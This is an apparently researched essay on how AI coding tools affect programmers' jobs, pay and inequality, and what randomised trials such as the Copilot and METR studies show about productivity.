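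The agent takes more of the senior's time, two hours per successful fix instead of half an hour, so a team whose seniors are already busy can't replace many juniors this way. But if the agent improved until 90% of its attempts succeeded and each took half an hour to review, the senior would spend about 33 minutes per successful fix, nearly the same as with the junior. The team could then replace the junior without overloading the senior. If reviews became even quicker, the team would need fewer seniors for the same amount of work.

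Agents have improved very quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the job, but autonomous agents also do more of the work around the code.

### Whether there would be other work to move to

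Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people found work that used other skills. Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. Amodei argues that AI may be different because it could substitute for human thinking in general. If so, AI could do many of the new jobs as soon as they appeared, and the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would no longer make up for those lost to automation.

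Even if new jobs appear, they might come too late or go to other people. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. According to Autor and Thompson, productivity surged for five decades during the Industrial Revolution before working-class living standards began to rise.

Amodei has made some of the best-known forecasts of job losses. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). In January 2026 he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of those jobs over the same period (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job may still exist.

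By May, Dario Amodei was saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time, making them ten times as productive. He also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause major disruption (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In June, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses whatever companies do to prevent them.

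Anthropic has since set out three scenarios for the American job market, each with a different level of disruption. Jassem (2026) covers them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. The job losses in the title would happen over four years. A scenario is a weaker claim than a forecast because it describes only what could happen.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has found no sign of such losses. He wrote in July 2026 that unemployment hadn't risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and he didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

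This makes the early end of Amodei's range look wrong, but it doesn't refute his 2025 forecast, which runs until 2030. The evidence is also weaker for entry-level jobs, because American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

### Who would own the gains

If AI takes over tasks, part of the money that used to go to wages goes to the owners of AI companies, data centres and chips. Leigh (2026) argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that this could make incomes more unequal even if AI narrows pay gaps between workers. He cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so households that already own a lot of capital gain most, and their advantage grows as they reinvest.

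Leigh also points out that factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas many companies now rent AI from a few suppliers, which he compares to toll roads. In the example of the ten programmers, a company that controlled the only good coding tool could charge close to $3,000 a feature, because that was the cost of having people write the code. The company would take nearly all the savings, and customers would get almost no price cut. If several companies offered similar tools, competition would push the charge down towards the cost of running them, and customers would get most of the benefit.

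The current low prices of AI tools may not last. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites technologist Shaun Warman's estimate that a serious user of a $20 monthly subscription consumes $80 to $150 of computing. Warman expects AI companies to raise prices or reserve their best models for large customers. In an extreme case, he thinks they might stop selling the tools and run their own law firms or hedge funds. His figures are rough, and cheaper computing would weaken the argument.

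Workers receive roughly 60% of the value that rich economies produce. Autor and Thompson worry that if human work stopped being scarce, most people would have nothing valuable to sell, however rich the economy became. They suggest giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, so that people would have income from capital as well as from work.

### Whether people are still needed to decide and check

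The main reply is that someone still has to specify what the software should do, check it and take responsibility for it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. By those figures, even instant and perfect coding would leave 39% to 91% of the work. They don't expect the rest to shrink much, because once AI can make a particular decision well, every competitor can use it for that decision, and people move on to harder ones.

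AI-written code still needs a lot of checking. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' commits. When developers let the agent work with little supervision, their commits introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits written by humans alone. The developers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and better agents should improve both figures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can require human accountability by law even if AI becomes reliable.

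This is a good argument that programming will still involve people, but it doesn't show how many. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, but one crane operator can lift what would otherwise take dozens of labourers. Similarly, a law could require a person to approve each release without requiring a team of ten to write it. The number of engineers would then depend on how much more software people wanted and how much of it one person could responsibly oversee.

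*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) leaves open whether AI will replace skilled workers. Its model assumes that tools that assist thinking replace the skill of carrying out a task, but whether they make human judgement more valuable depends on the type of tool. For example, an agent that writes whatever an engineer specifies makes a good specification more valuable, while one that can also work out what customers need could replace some of her judgement.

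### What evidence would settle it

A fall in junior hiring fits both accounts, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs that consist mainly of writing code to decline, and they note that this was happening before AI. The pay and employment of senior engineers are a better test. If specifying and checking software remain scarce skills, both should hold up as agents improve. If both fell while companies kept producing more software, that would be strong evidence that AI was replacing skilled workers.

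It would also help to know how much human time each finished change takes. If that time kept falling with every new generation of agents, and the software had no more faults than before, checking would be shrinking along with coding, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the time fell but faults rose, teams would be checking less carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is too little data on how often people use agents for important work without proper supervision.

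The total amount that companies pay programmers distinguishes the two AI cases in the table above better than labour's share of income does, because labour's share falls in both, including the one where programmers get a raise. Layoff announcements are also unreliable. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts to their workforce in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use.

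In the longer run, the strongest version of the replacement argument depends on whether people or AI agents do the new work. American statistical agencies recently began to recognise "forward deployed engineer" as an occupation, as they did with "data scientist" a few years earlier. If companies keep hiring people for new jobs like these, AI isn't yet a general substitute for human thinking. Amodei's fear of lasting job losses becomes much more plausible if companies give the new tasks straight to agents.

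## The case that uneven adoption will widen inequality

AI could benefit every adopter and still leave the workforce more unequal if most adopters already earned more than average. Acemoglu expects something like this. In the Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*, he disputes that AI tools will be democratising, because using them takes education, quantitative skills and familiarity with computers.

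Groups of workers can differ in how many of them use AI, how much more productive it makes the users, and how much of that gain reaches their pay. Multiplying the three gives the group's average pay rise. Suppose 60% of a company's engineers use AI, it makes them 20% more productive, and half of that gain reaches their pay. Engineers' pay then rises by an average of 6%. If 20% of the company's clerks use AI, it makes them 10% more productive, and a quarter of that gain reaches their pay, clerks' pay rises by an average of 0.5%. The engineers' average raise is twelve times the clerks', even though the two groups differ by no more than a factor of three on any one of the three measures.

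So far, the gap in use seems to matter more than the gap in what users gain. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. They found that 74% of workers with a graduate degree used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of high-school graduates. The shares who used it that often and saved an hour or more a week with it were 59% and 20%, so among users, about 80% and 67% saved that much. The workers estimated their own savings, and the one-hour cut-off hides how much the heaviest users save. Half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers.

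When everyone has the same access, AI may help less educated people more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated participants. Outside experiments, however, higher earners more often report benefiting. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census Bureau data in which 53% of AI users earning more than $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000.

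Much less is known about who keeps the gain. Danish researchers detected no effect on adopters' earnings by mid-2024, which would leave little to divide unequally. Some employers take the gain by expecting more work. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% at workplaces where only a few people use it.

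### Who uses AI at work

The most detailed American figures come from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

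Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI exceeds 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeds 70% in only about one in six. The share who use it for a particular task is lower, exceeding half for fewer than 3% of tasks and reaching 70% for none.

Programmers have one of the highest rates of AI use at work. About 79% of software developers and 81% of computer programmers use it, compared with 11% of housekeepers and 8% of receptionists. If uneven adoption widens inequality, programmers as a group should pull ahead of most other workers, and the roughly one in five who don't use AI should fall behind their colleagues.

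Some workers use AI for much of their work, while colleagues who do the same tasks hardly use it. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, so these characteristics explain little of the remaining variation. Accounting for the individual worker raises it to 44%.

Surveys that compare income groups nevertheless find large gaps, mainly because high earners tend to have jobs that suit AI. In a Financial Times poll of about 4,000 American and British workers, conducted with the research company Focaldata in February and March 2026, more than 60% of the best-paid used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners. Most of this difference was between occupations. Junior and senior software developers used AI at similar rates, as did junior and senior lawyers, but all used it much more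 than people in lower-paid jobs in the same industries.

Two American surveys show the same pattern, though they define use differently. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers use at work over the previous year. *How many Americans are using AI*, from USAFacts, gives Census Bureau figures for households, which include use for school or at home.

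| Survey | What counts as use | Lower group | Higher group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Times, early 2026 | Daily | 16% (lower earners) | Over 60% (best-paid) |
| Liberty Street Economics, November 2025 | At work in the past year | 15.9% (under $50,000) | 66.3% (over $200,000) |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | For work, at least monthly | 30% (high-school graduates) | 74% (graduate degree) |
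| USAFacts, June 2025 | Anyone in the household, for any purpose, in two months | 40.2% (under $25,000) | 76.7% ($150,000 or more) |

The gap is much narrower in the household figures, where poorer people are about half as likely as richer people to use AI, rather than a quarter as likely. This means many low earners live with someone who uses AI, or use it themselves outside work, but they seem to lack a reason or permission to use it in their jobs.

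Women also use AI less than men. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI could save time. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The researchers also linked the answers to official records and found that users had earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed.

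The gender gap looks smaller in surveys of the whole workforce. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 points across 35 European countries in 2024, mostly among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In many other jobs, hardly any men or women used AI.

### How a productivity gap becomes a pay gap

Economists have a standard formula for what happens to pay when one group of workers becomes more productive than another. It divides the workforce into skilled and unskilled, which usually means with and without a college education. In the model that Acemoglu and Autor (2023), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, set out, relative pay is

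$$\frac{w_H}{w_L} = \left(\frac{A_H}{A_L}\right)^{\frac{s-1}{s}} \left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1}{s}}$$

Here $w_H$ is a skilled worker's pay, $A_H$ is her productivity and $H$ is the number of skilled workers. The terms $w_L$, $A_L$ and $L$ are the same quantities for unskilled workers, and $s$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. If the number of workers in each group doesn't change, only the first bracket matters.

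*Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) cites a well-known estimate by the economists Katz and Murphy that puts $s$, the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, at about 1.4. The exponent, $(s-1)/s$, is then 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If AI makes skilled workers 10% more productive relative to unskilled workers, their relative pay rises by only about 2.8%, since $1.1^{0.29} \approx 1.028$.

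The rest of the gain disappears because the price of skilled work falls. Each skilled worker now supplies 10% more of it, and employers will use the extra only if it gets cheaper compared with unskilled work. With $s = 1.4$, the relative price of a unit of skilled work falls by 6.6%. A skilled worker sells 1.10 times as many units at 0.934 times the price, so her earnings relative to an unskilled worker's rise by 2.8%. The freelancers who undercut each other in the earlier example lost part of their gain in the same way.

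If $s$ were below 1, the fall in the relative price would more than cancel the productivity gain, and skilled workers' relative pay would fall. For example, surgeons who operate faster need more nurses to look after the patients, which could raise nurses' pay by more than surgeons'. With $s = 0.7$, a 10% relative productivity gain for the skilled would lower their relative pay by 4%.

The formula also gives the effect of an adoption gap on relative pay. Suppose 60% of skilled workers and 16% of unskilled workers use AI, and AI makes every user 20% more productive. Average productivity then rises by 12% among skilled workers and 3.2% among unskilled workers. With $s = 1.4$, this raises skilled workers' pay relative to unskilled workers' pay by 2.4%. The table compares this with what would happen if everyone used AI.

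| Share using AI (skilled, unskilled) | Gain for each user (skilled, unskilled) | Change in skilled workers' relative pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 16% | 20%, 20% | +2.4% |
| 100%, 100% | 20%, 20% | 0 |
| 100%, 100% | 20%, 10% | +2.5% |
| 100%, 100% | 10%, 20% | −2.5% |

Once all workers use AI, the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers returns to its pre-AI level only if both groups gain equally from it. If skilled workers gain twice as much, the gap stays about as wide as it was when most unskilled workers had no AI, but if unskilled workers gain twice as much, it ends up narrower than before AI.

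These effects are modest because skilled and unskilled workers do different work. Two programmers at the same level do nearly the same work, so an employer can easily swap one for the other and $s$ is very high. A 20% productivity gap between them could then become a pay gap of almost 20% once employers noticed it and adjusted salaries. Uneven adoption could therefore open larger pay gaps within an occupation than between graduates and everyone else.

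In this model, unskilled workers also gain in absolute terms. If skilled workers receive 60% of all pay and become 10% more productive, their pay rises by about 7%. Unskilled pay rises by about 4%, because skilled workers' higher output makes unskilled work more valuable. Someone who mainly cares about the living standards of low-paid workers could consider this a good result even though inequality has grown.

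Acemoglu and Restrepo think the formula leaves out too much. It predicts that unskilled pay never falls when technology advances, but unskilled pay in the United States fell notably over the four decades before they wrote. The formula also can't explain the rise in graduates' relative pay between 1963 and 1987 unless skilled workers' productivity grew by 11.3% a year, which would have made productivity in the whole economy grow faster than it did.

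Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that machines took over tasks that unskilled workers used to do. In their model, relative pay depends on the share of its tasks that each group loses. A worker can therefore lose from AI that somebody else adopts. If a manager starts using AI to prepare invoices, the bookkeeper who used to prepare them has less to do, and learning to use AI herself may not get the task back. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that AI could also take over tasks that skilled workers do, which would tend to narrow the pay gap.

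### What stops people from using AI

Many employees can't decide for themselves whether to use AI. In the New York Fed survey, 37% of workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. Training is scarcer. While 38% said it was important to them, only 15.9% said their employer offered any.

Workers are much more likely to use AI when their employers encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and compared people of similar age and experience in the same occupation. Of those whose employers encouraged them to use AI chatbots, 83% had used one for work and 21% used one daily, compared with 47% and 8% of those without encouragement.

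Where employers encouraged chatbot use, the gender gap in use was also much smaller, at 5 percentage points instead of 12. Where they provided training, it was 3.6 points. Bans cut use to about a third of its usual level, but most of the gender gap remained, perhaps because men were more willing to break the rule, as a study of Norwegian students had found.

Employers didn't choose at random whether to encourage AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of company that does. But the results held up when Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for company size, age and productivity, and for each worker's exact tasks. They also got similar results when they relied on colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because enthusiastic users noticed encouragement that others missed.

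Encouragement without training, however, may have widened the gender gap in *frequent* use, even though it narrowed the gap in having ever used a chatbot. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that among Americans who had used AI at work, 30% of men but only 17% of women had used it every day in the previous week. An employer who counted only how many staff had tried AI could therefore conclude that the gap had closed when men were still getting much more out of it.

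Training seems to help in other countries too. The Financial Times poll found that it was the biggest driver of AI use at work, and Google's chief economist told the paper that one training session had tripled daily use among British women over 55. Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in that result. Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without it. But companies may train the people most likely to benefit, which would exaggerate the effect of training.

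The workers who most want AI training often can't get it. The New York Fed researchers asked people without it how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that provided extensive AI training. Most would give up nothing, but the average was 11.4%. Workers without a degree would give up more than graduates, although they were among the least likely to have training available.

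#### Large companies and expensive tools

Larger American firms are more likely to use AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, which puts overall use at 17–20% of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. But in Denmark, large employers were no more likely than small ones to encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest this is because many chatbots are free and easy to start using, while earlier technologies such as robots required a large investment. Large companies were, however, more likely to have their own customised chatbots.

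Which companies adopt AI could affect the pay of people who don't use it. *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*, a London Business School article by one of the school's economics professors, argues that the least advanced firms in an industry set a floor for everyone's wages. Suppose a small web agency can afford to pay its programmers only $50,000. A more productive rival can hire them for slightly more. If better technology let the agency pay $55,000, the rival would have to raise its offer too. If only the rival got the technology, it could keep paying about $50,000 and take the gain as profit. The argument comes from research on automation in general, and it would apply less well to AI if the agency used the technology to manage without programmers.

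The price of the best tools can widen the gap even when employers apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose an advanced AI subscription costs $200 a month. For a programmer who costs her employer $60 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves her 3 hours and 20 minutes a month. For a receptionist who costs $20 an hour, it has to save 10 hours. An employer who buys the tool only when it saves more than it costs will give it to the programmer first, and the receptionist may have to use a free version.

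A worker who pays for the tool herself faces the same problem. The subscription would take 2% of a $120,000 salary but 8% of a $30,000 one. The price would hardly matter if free tools were nearly as good. But Warman expects AI companies to reserve their best models for large customers. If they do, small firms and self-employed workers might not be able to buy those models at a price they could afford.

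### Whether the gap will close, as it did with computers

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects the inequality to "sort itself out". He told the Financial Times that the same pattern appeared when personal computers arrived, and that the disparity evened out as their use spread. He would worry more if the AI gap took a decade or two to close.

More than twenty years after the personal computer came to market, workers with less education were still far less likely to use a computer at work. In 1993, about 10% of workers who hadn't finished high school used one, compared with about 70% of college graduates, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. By 2003, the figures were 15.7% and 83.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the gap had grown from about 60 percentage points to 68.

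Computer ownership at home also spread unevenly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Ownership Up Sharply in the 1990s* reports that the share of college-graduate households with a computer rose from 24% in 1990 to 56% in 1997. That year, fewer than 12% of households headed by someone without a high-school education had one.

As computers spread, the pay gap between American college and high-school graduates grew from 38% in 1979 to 55% in 1989, according to the economist Alan Krueger. He estimated that computers accounted for between a third and a half of the increase in how much an extra year of education added to pay. The true effect was smaller if the pay of people who got computers would have risen faster anyway. But even a temporary gap in adoption can affect people for much of their careers.

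A widening percentage-point gap in adoption doesn't by itself mean that the gap will last. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few new users are left. If one group starts later on the same curve, the gap grows for a while before it shrinks. It is therefore more useful to measure how many years the slower group is behind.

By a rough calculation, lower earners could reach high earners' present level of AI use in a little over six years, sooner than the decade or two that Frey worries about. In the New York Fed survey, the ratio of users to non-users was about 2 among workers earning over $200,000 and about 0.19 among those earning under $50,000. On the simplest S-shaped adoption curve, this ratio grows by the same percentage every year. In the Danish occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, the share of workers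 who had used ChatGPT rose from 39.8% in 2023 to 49.1% in 2024, so the ratio grew by about 46%. The calculation assumes that lower earners would follow the same curve at that pace.

The same calculation would have been badly wrong for computers, because adoption didn't follow the same curve in each group. Among workers without a high-school education, the number of computer users per non-user grew by only about 5% a year between 1993 and 2003. At that pace, they would have needed about another fifty years to reach the 1993 level for graduates. Many of them were cooks, cleaners or labourers, who had little reason to use a computer at work, however cheap it became.

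The AI gap will close only if AI becomes useful in low-paid jobs as well as available to the people who do them. This seems most likely in office work. Bick and colleagues used exposure scores to predict how many workers in each occupation would use AI. They predicted that 54% of receptionists would use it, but under 8% did, and they found similar shortfalls among bank tellers and medical secretaries. They suspect that confidentiality rules, rigid procedures and limited technical skills hold these workers back. Employers could remove some of those obstacles quickly. It's less clear what would close the gap for tasks such as driving trucks or preparing treatment rooms, for which none of the workers surveyed used generative AI.

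The gender gap fits Frey's account better. In Denmark it fell from 15.9 points in 2023 to 12.3 in 2024, while total use grew. If it kept falling by 3.6 points a year, it would disappear by about 2028. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers caused much of the drop, since most of them introduced their AI policies between the two surveys. Men and women in the same occupation also have similar tasks, so the work itself doesn't prevent women from catching up.

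### Whether better tools will reopen it

AI keeps changing while people are still learning to use it. A programmer who mastered autocomplete in 2023 was behind again in 2025 if her colleagues had moved on to coding agents and she had not. Each new generation of tools may reach workers in the same order as the last, starting with well-paid people whose employers pay for the tools and training.

Suppose a new generation of tools arrives every two years, each one makes its users 10% more productive, and low-paid workers adopt each generation six years after high-paid workers do. Low-paid workers eventually adopt every generation, but they are always three behind. AI then raises the productivity of high-paid workers relative to low-paid workers by a factor of $1.1^3 = 1.33$. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 between the two groups, the relative pay of high-paid workers rises by about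 8.5%.

In this example the gap lasts as long as new generations of AI keep arriving, but it doesn't keep growing. It would grow if the generations came faster, if each one brought a larger gain than the last, or if low-paid workers took longer and longer to catch up. It would shrink if AI stopped improving or if newer tools were easier to adopt.

Some evidence suggests that people who have learned one use of AI pick up others more easily. Bick and colleagues found that workers who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in their jobs. That could be because enthusiasts start early, so the researchers also looked at people whose other tasks happened to be ones for which most workers use AI. When a worker's use of AI in her other tasks rose by 10 percentage points for this reason, she became 5 to 7 percentage points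 more likely to use it for the task in question.

This kind of learning gives early adopters a head start each time a new use for AI appears, which tends to widen the gap. But it also means that a late adopter has to do most of the learning only once. A receptionist who learns to use AI for letters may soon be using it for schedules and translations as well, so a single training course could help her with more than the task it teaches.

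Economists disagree about whether more capable AI will demand more skill from its users. Christopher Pissarides, who has studied how automation affects jobs, told the Financial Times that a person's intelligence matters more as technology becomes more intelligent. Bailey similarly argues that managing several AI agents takes clear writing, delegation and careful checking, which people with more education and income already tend to be better at.

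On the other hand, using a coding agent requires much less knowledge of programming languages than using autocomplete did. Companies are also building AI into ordinary software, where people use it without deciding to. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may miss such use, because workers don't always realise they are using AI. A clerk may never take a course or buy a subscription, but she benefits as soon as her employer updates her email program to one that drafts replies.

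## How much faster programmers work with AI

In one randomised trial, programmers using AI finished a task in less than half the usual time, while in another, tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. The trials covered different tools and kinds of work, and programmers with very different experience. The optimists, the people who expect AI to replace programmers and the people who worry about inequality all assume that AI makes its users faster.

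Most of the results are changes in how long a task takes, which are easy to confuse with changes in speed. If AI cuts the time by 50%, a programmer works twice as fast. If it cuts the time by 20%, she works 1.25 times as fast, and if it increases the time by 20%, she works 0.83 times as fast.

### The autocomplete trials

The best-known figure comes from a trial of GitHub Copilot that Sida Peng and colleagues published in 2023, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. They asked 95 developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes that GitHub's own researchers ran the trial and that the result of this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity number in the literature. The figure is often misquoted. For example, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration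 in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls it a 55.8% increase in productivity, but taking 55.8% less time means working about 2.3 times as fast.

A set exercise can't show how much Copilot helps with a programmer's normal work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments at three companies, where a total of 4,867 developers did their normal work. Microsoft gave Copilot to a random group of developers and made the rest wait seven months. Accenture did the same, with a four-month wait. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, gave Copilot to everyone over two months, but some teams got it up to six weeks before others.

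Across the three experiments, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%.

Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, reports that output rose by 27% to 39% among recent hires and junior developers, and by 8% to 13% among senior ones. Juniors were also more likely to use the tool, Copilot. Adoption averaged only about 60% after a year, even though Copilot was easy to use. The researchers couldn't see the code, so they don't know whether its quality changed.

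Both results describe autocomplete rather than agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, wanted to measure AI's effect on more realistic work. They thought writing a web server, the task in Peng's study, was unusually well suited to AI, because models have probably seen many similar programs in training. They also distrusted counts of pull requests as a measure of output, since a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them. So they defined each task in advance and measured how long it took.

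The METR researchers recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them regularly for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, each expected to take up to about two hours. She estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether she could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, she could use any tool or none, and most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, she could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete. She usually recorded her screen while working. She then opened a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported her total time.

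The researchers defined the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saves time. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin tosses had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. After correcting for this with the developers' own estimates of difficulty, the researchers found that tasks took 19% *longer* with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

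Hardly anyone expected this, including the developers who had just done the work.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 34 economists' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds.

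#### Why AI slowed them down

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI helped them little, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. AI performed badly on such large projects. It also lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of how things worked. Its code was unreliable, so developers accepted less than 44% of it, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to keep using it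 on tasks they could have done faster by hand.

Inexperience with Cursor does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Developers may also have done more than the tasks required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others. With only 16 developers, the trial was too small to confirm any single explanation.

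One participant, who maintains a program that imitates a web browser, later described his 19 tasks. He was surprised by how badly Cursor's agent matched the style of the existing code, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then make a bizarre mistake. In a long exchange with him, a model from Google defended a constant that the official web standard didn't contain. He had expected one batch of tests to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

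Even so, he found repetitive work more enjoyable with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. He doubted it was any faster. One reason people misjudge the time they save may be that an hour of correcting an agent feels shorter than an hour of typing out similar tests. Some other developers also told the researchers that working with AI took less effort.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to everyone. They thought AI might well speed up people who were starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help even experienced developers on large projects. The 19% figure was measured with AI from the first half of 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed, so it is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with AI now. The finding about people's judgement may hold for longer, since better models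 don't obviously make anyone better at guessing how long a task would have taken without AI.

### METR's second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. They provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

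In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their new data were unreliable. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain either result. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

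Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. If she submits them all to the trial, the average measured saving will be about 27%.

But every task she submits has a 50% chance of landing in the group without AI. She doesn't mind that for the first 60, where AI hardly helps. She would hate to do the other 40 by hand, so she submits only 10 of those and does the remaining 30 with AI outside the trial. The average saving across the 70 tasks in the trial is about 13%, half of what it would have been with all 100, even though the coin toss was fair and AI is just as useful to her.

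When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The same bias arises when programmers refuse to take part. Those who gain most from AI lose the most by giving it up for half their tasks, so they are the most likely to refuse, and the average then leaves out their gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to put up with working without AI.

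Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. If a developer records an hour for a task but spent half of it on another, the trial understates how much time AI saved her.

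METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. The trial did not measure how much time AI saved on the tasks that developers withheld, and AI could help most on those tasks.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much difference the missing tasks make. TFD found an average time saving of 6% in the whole dataset and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest gains.

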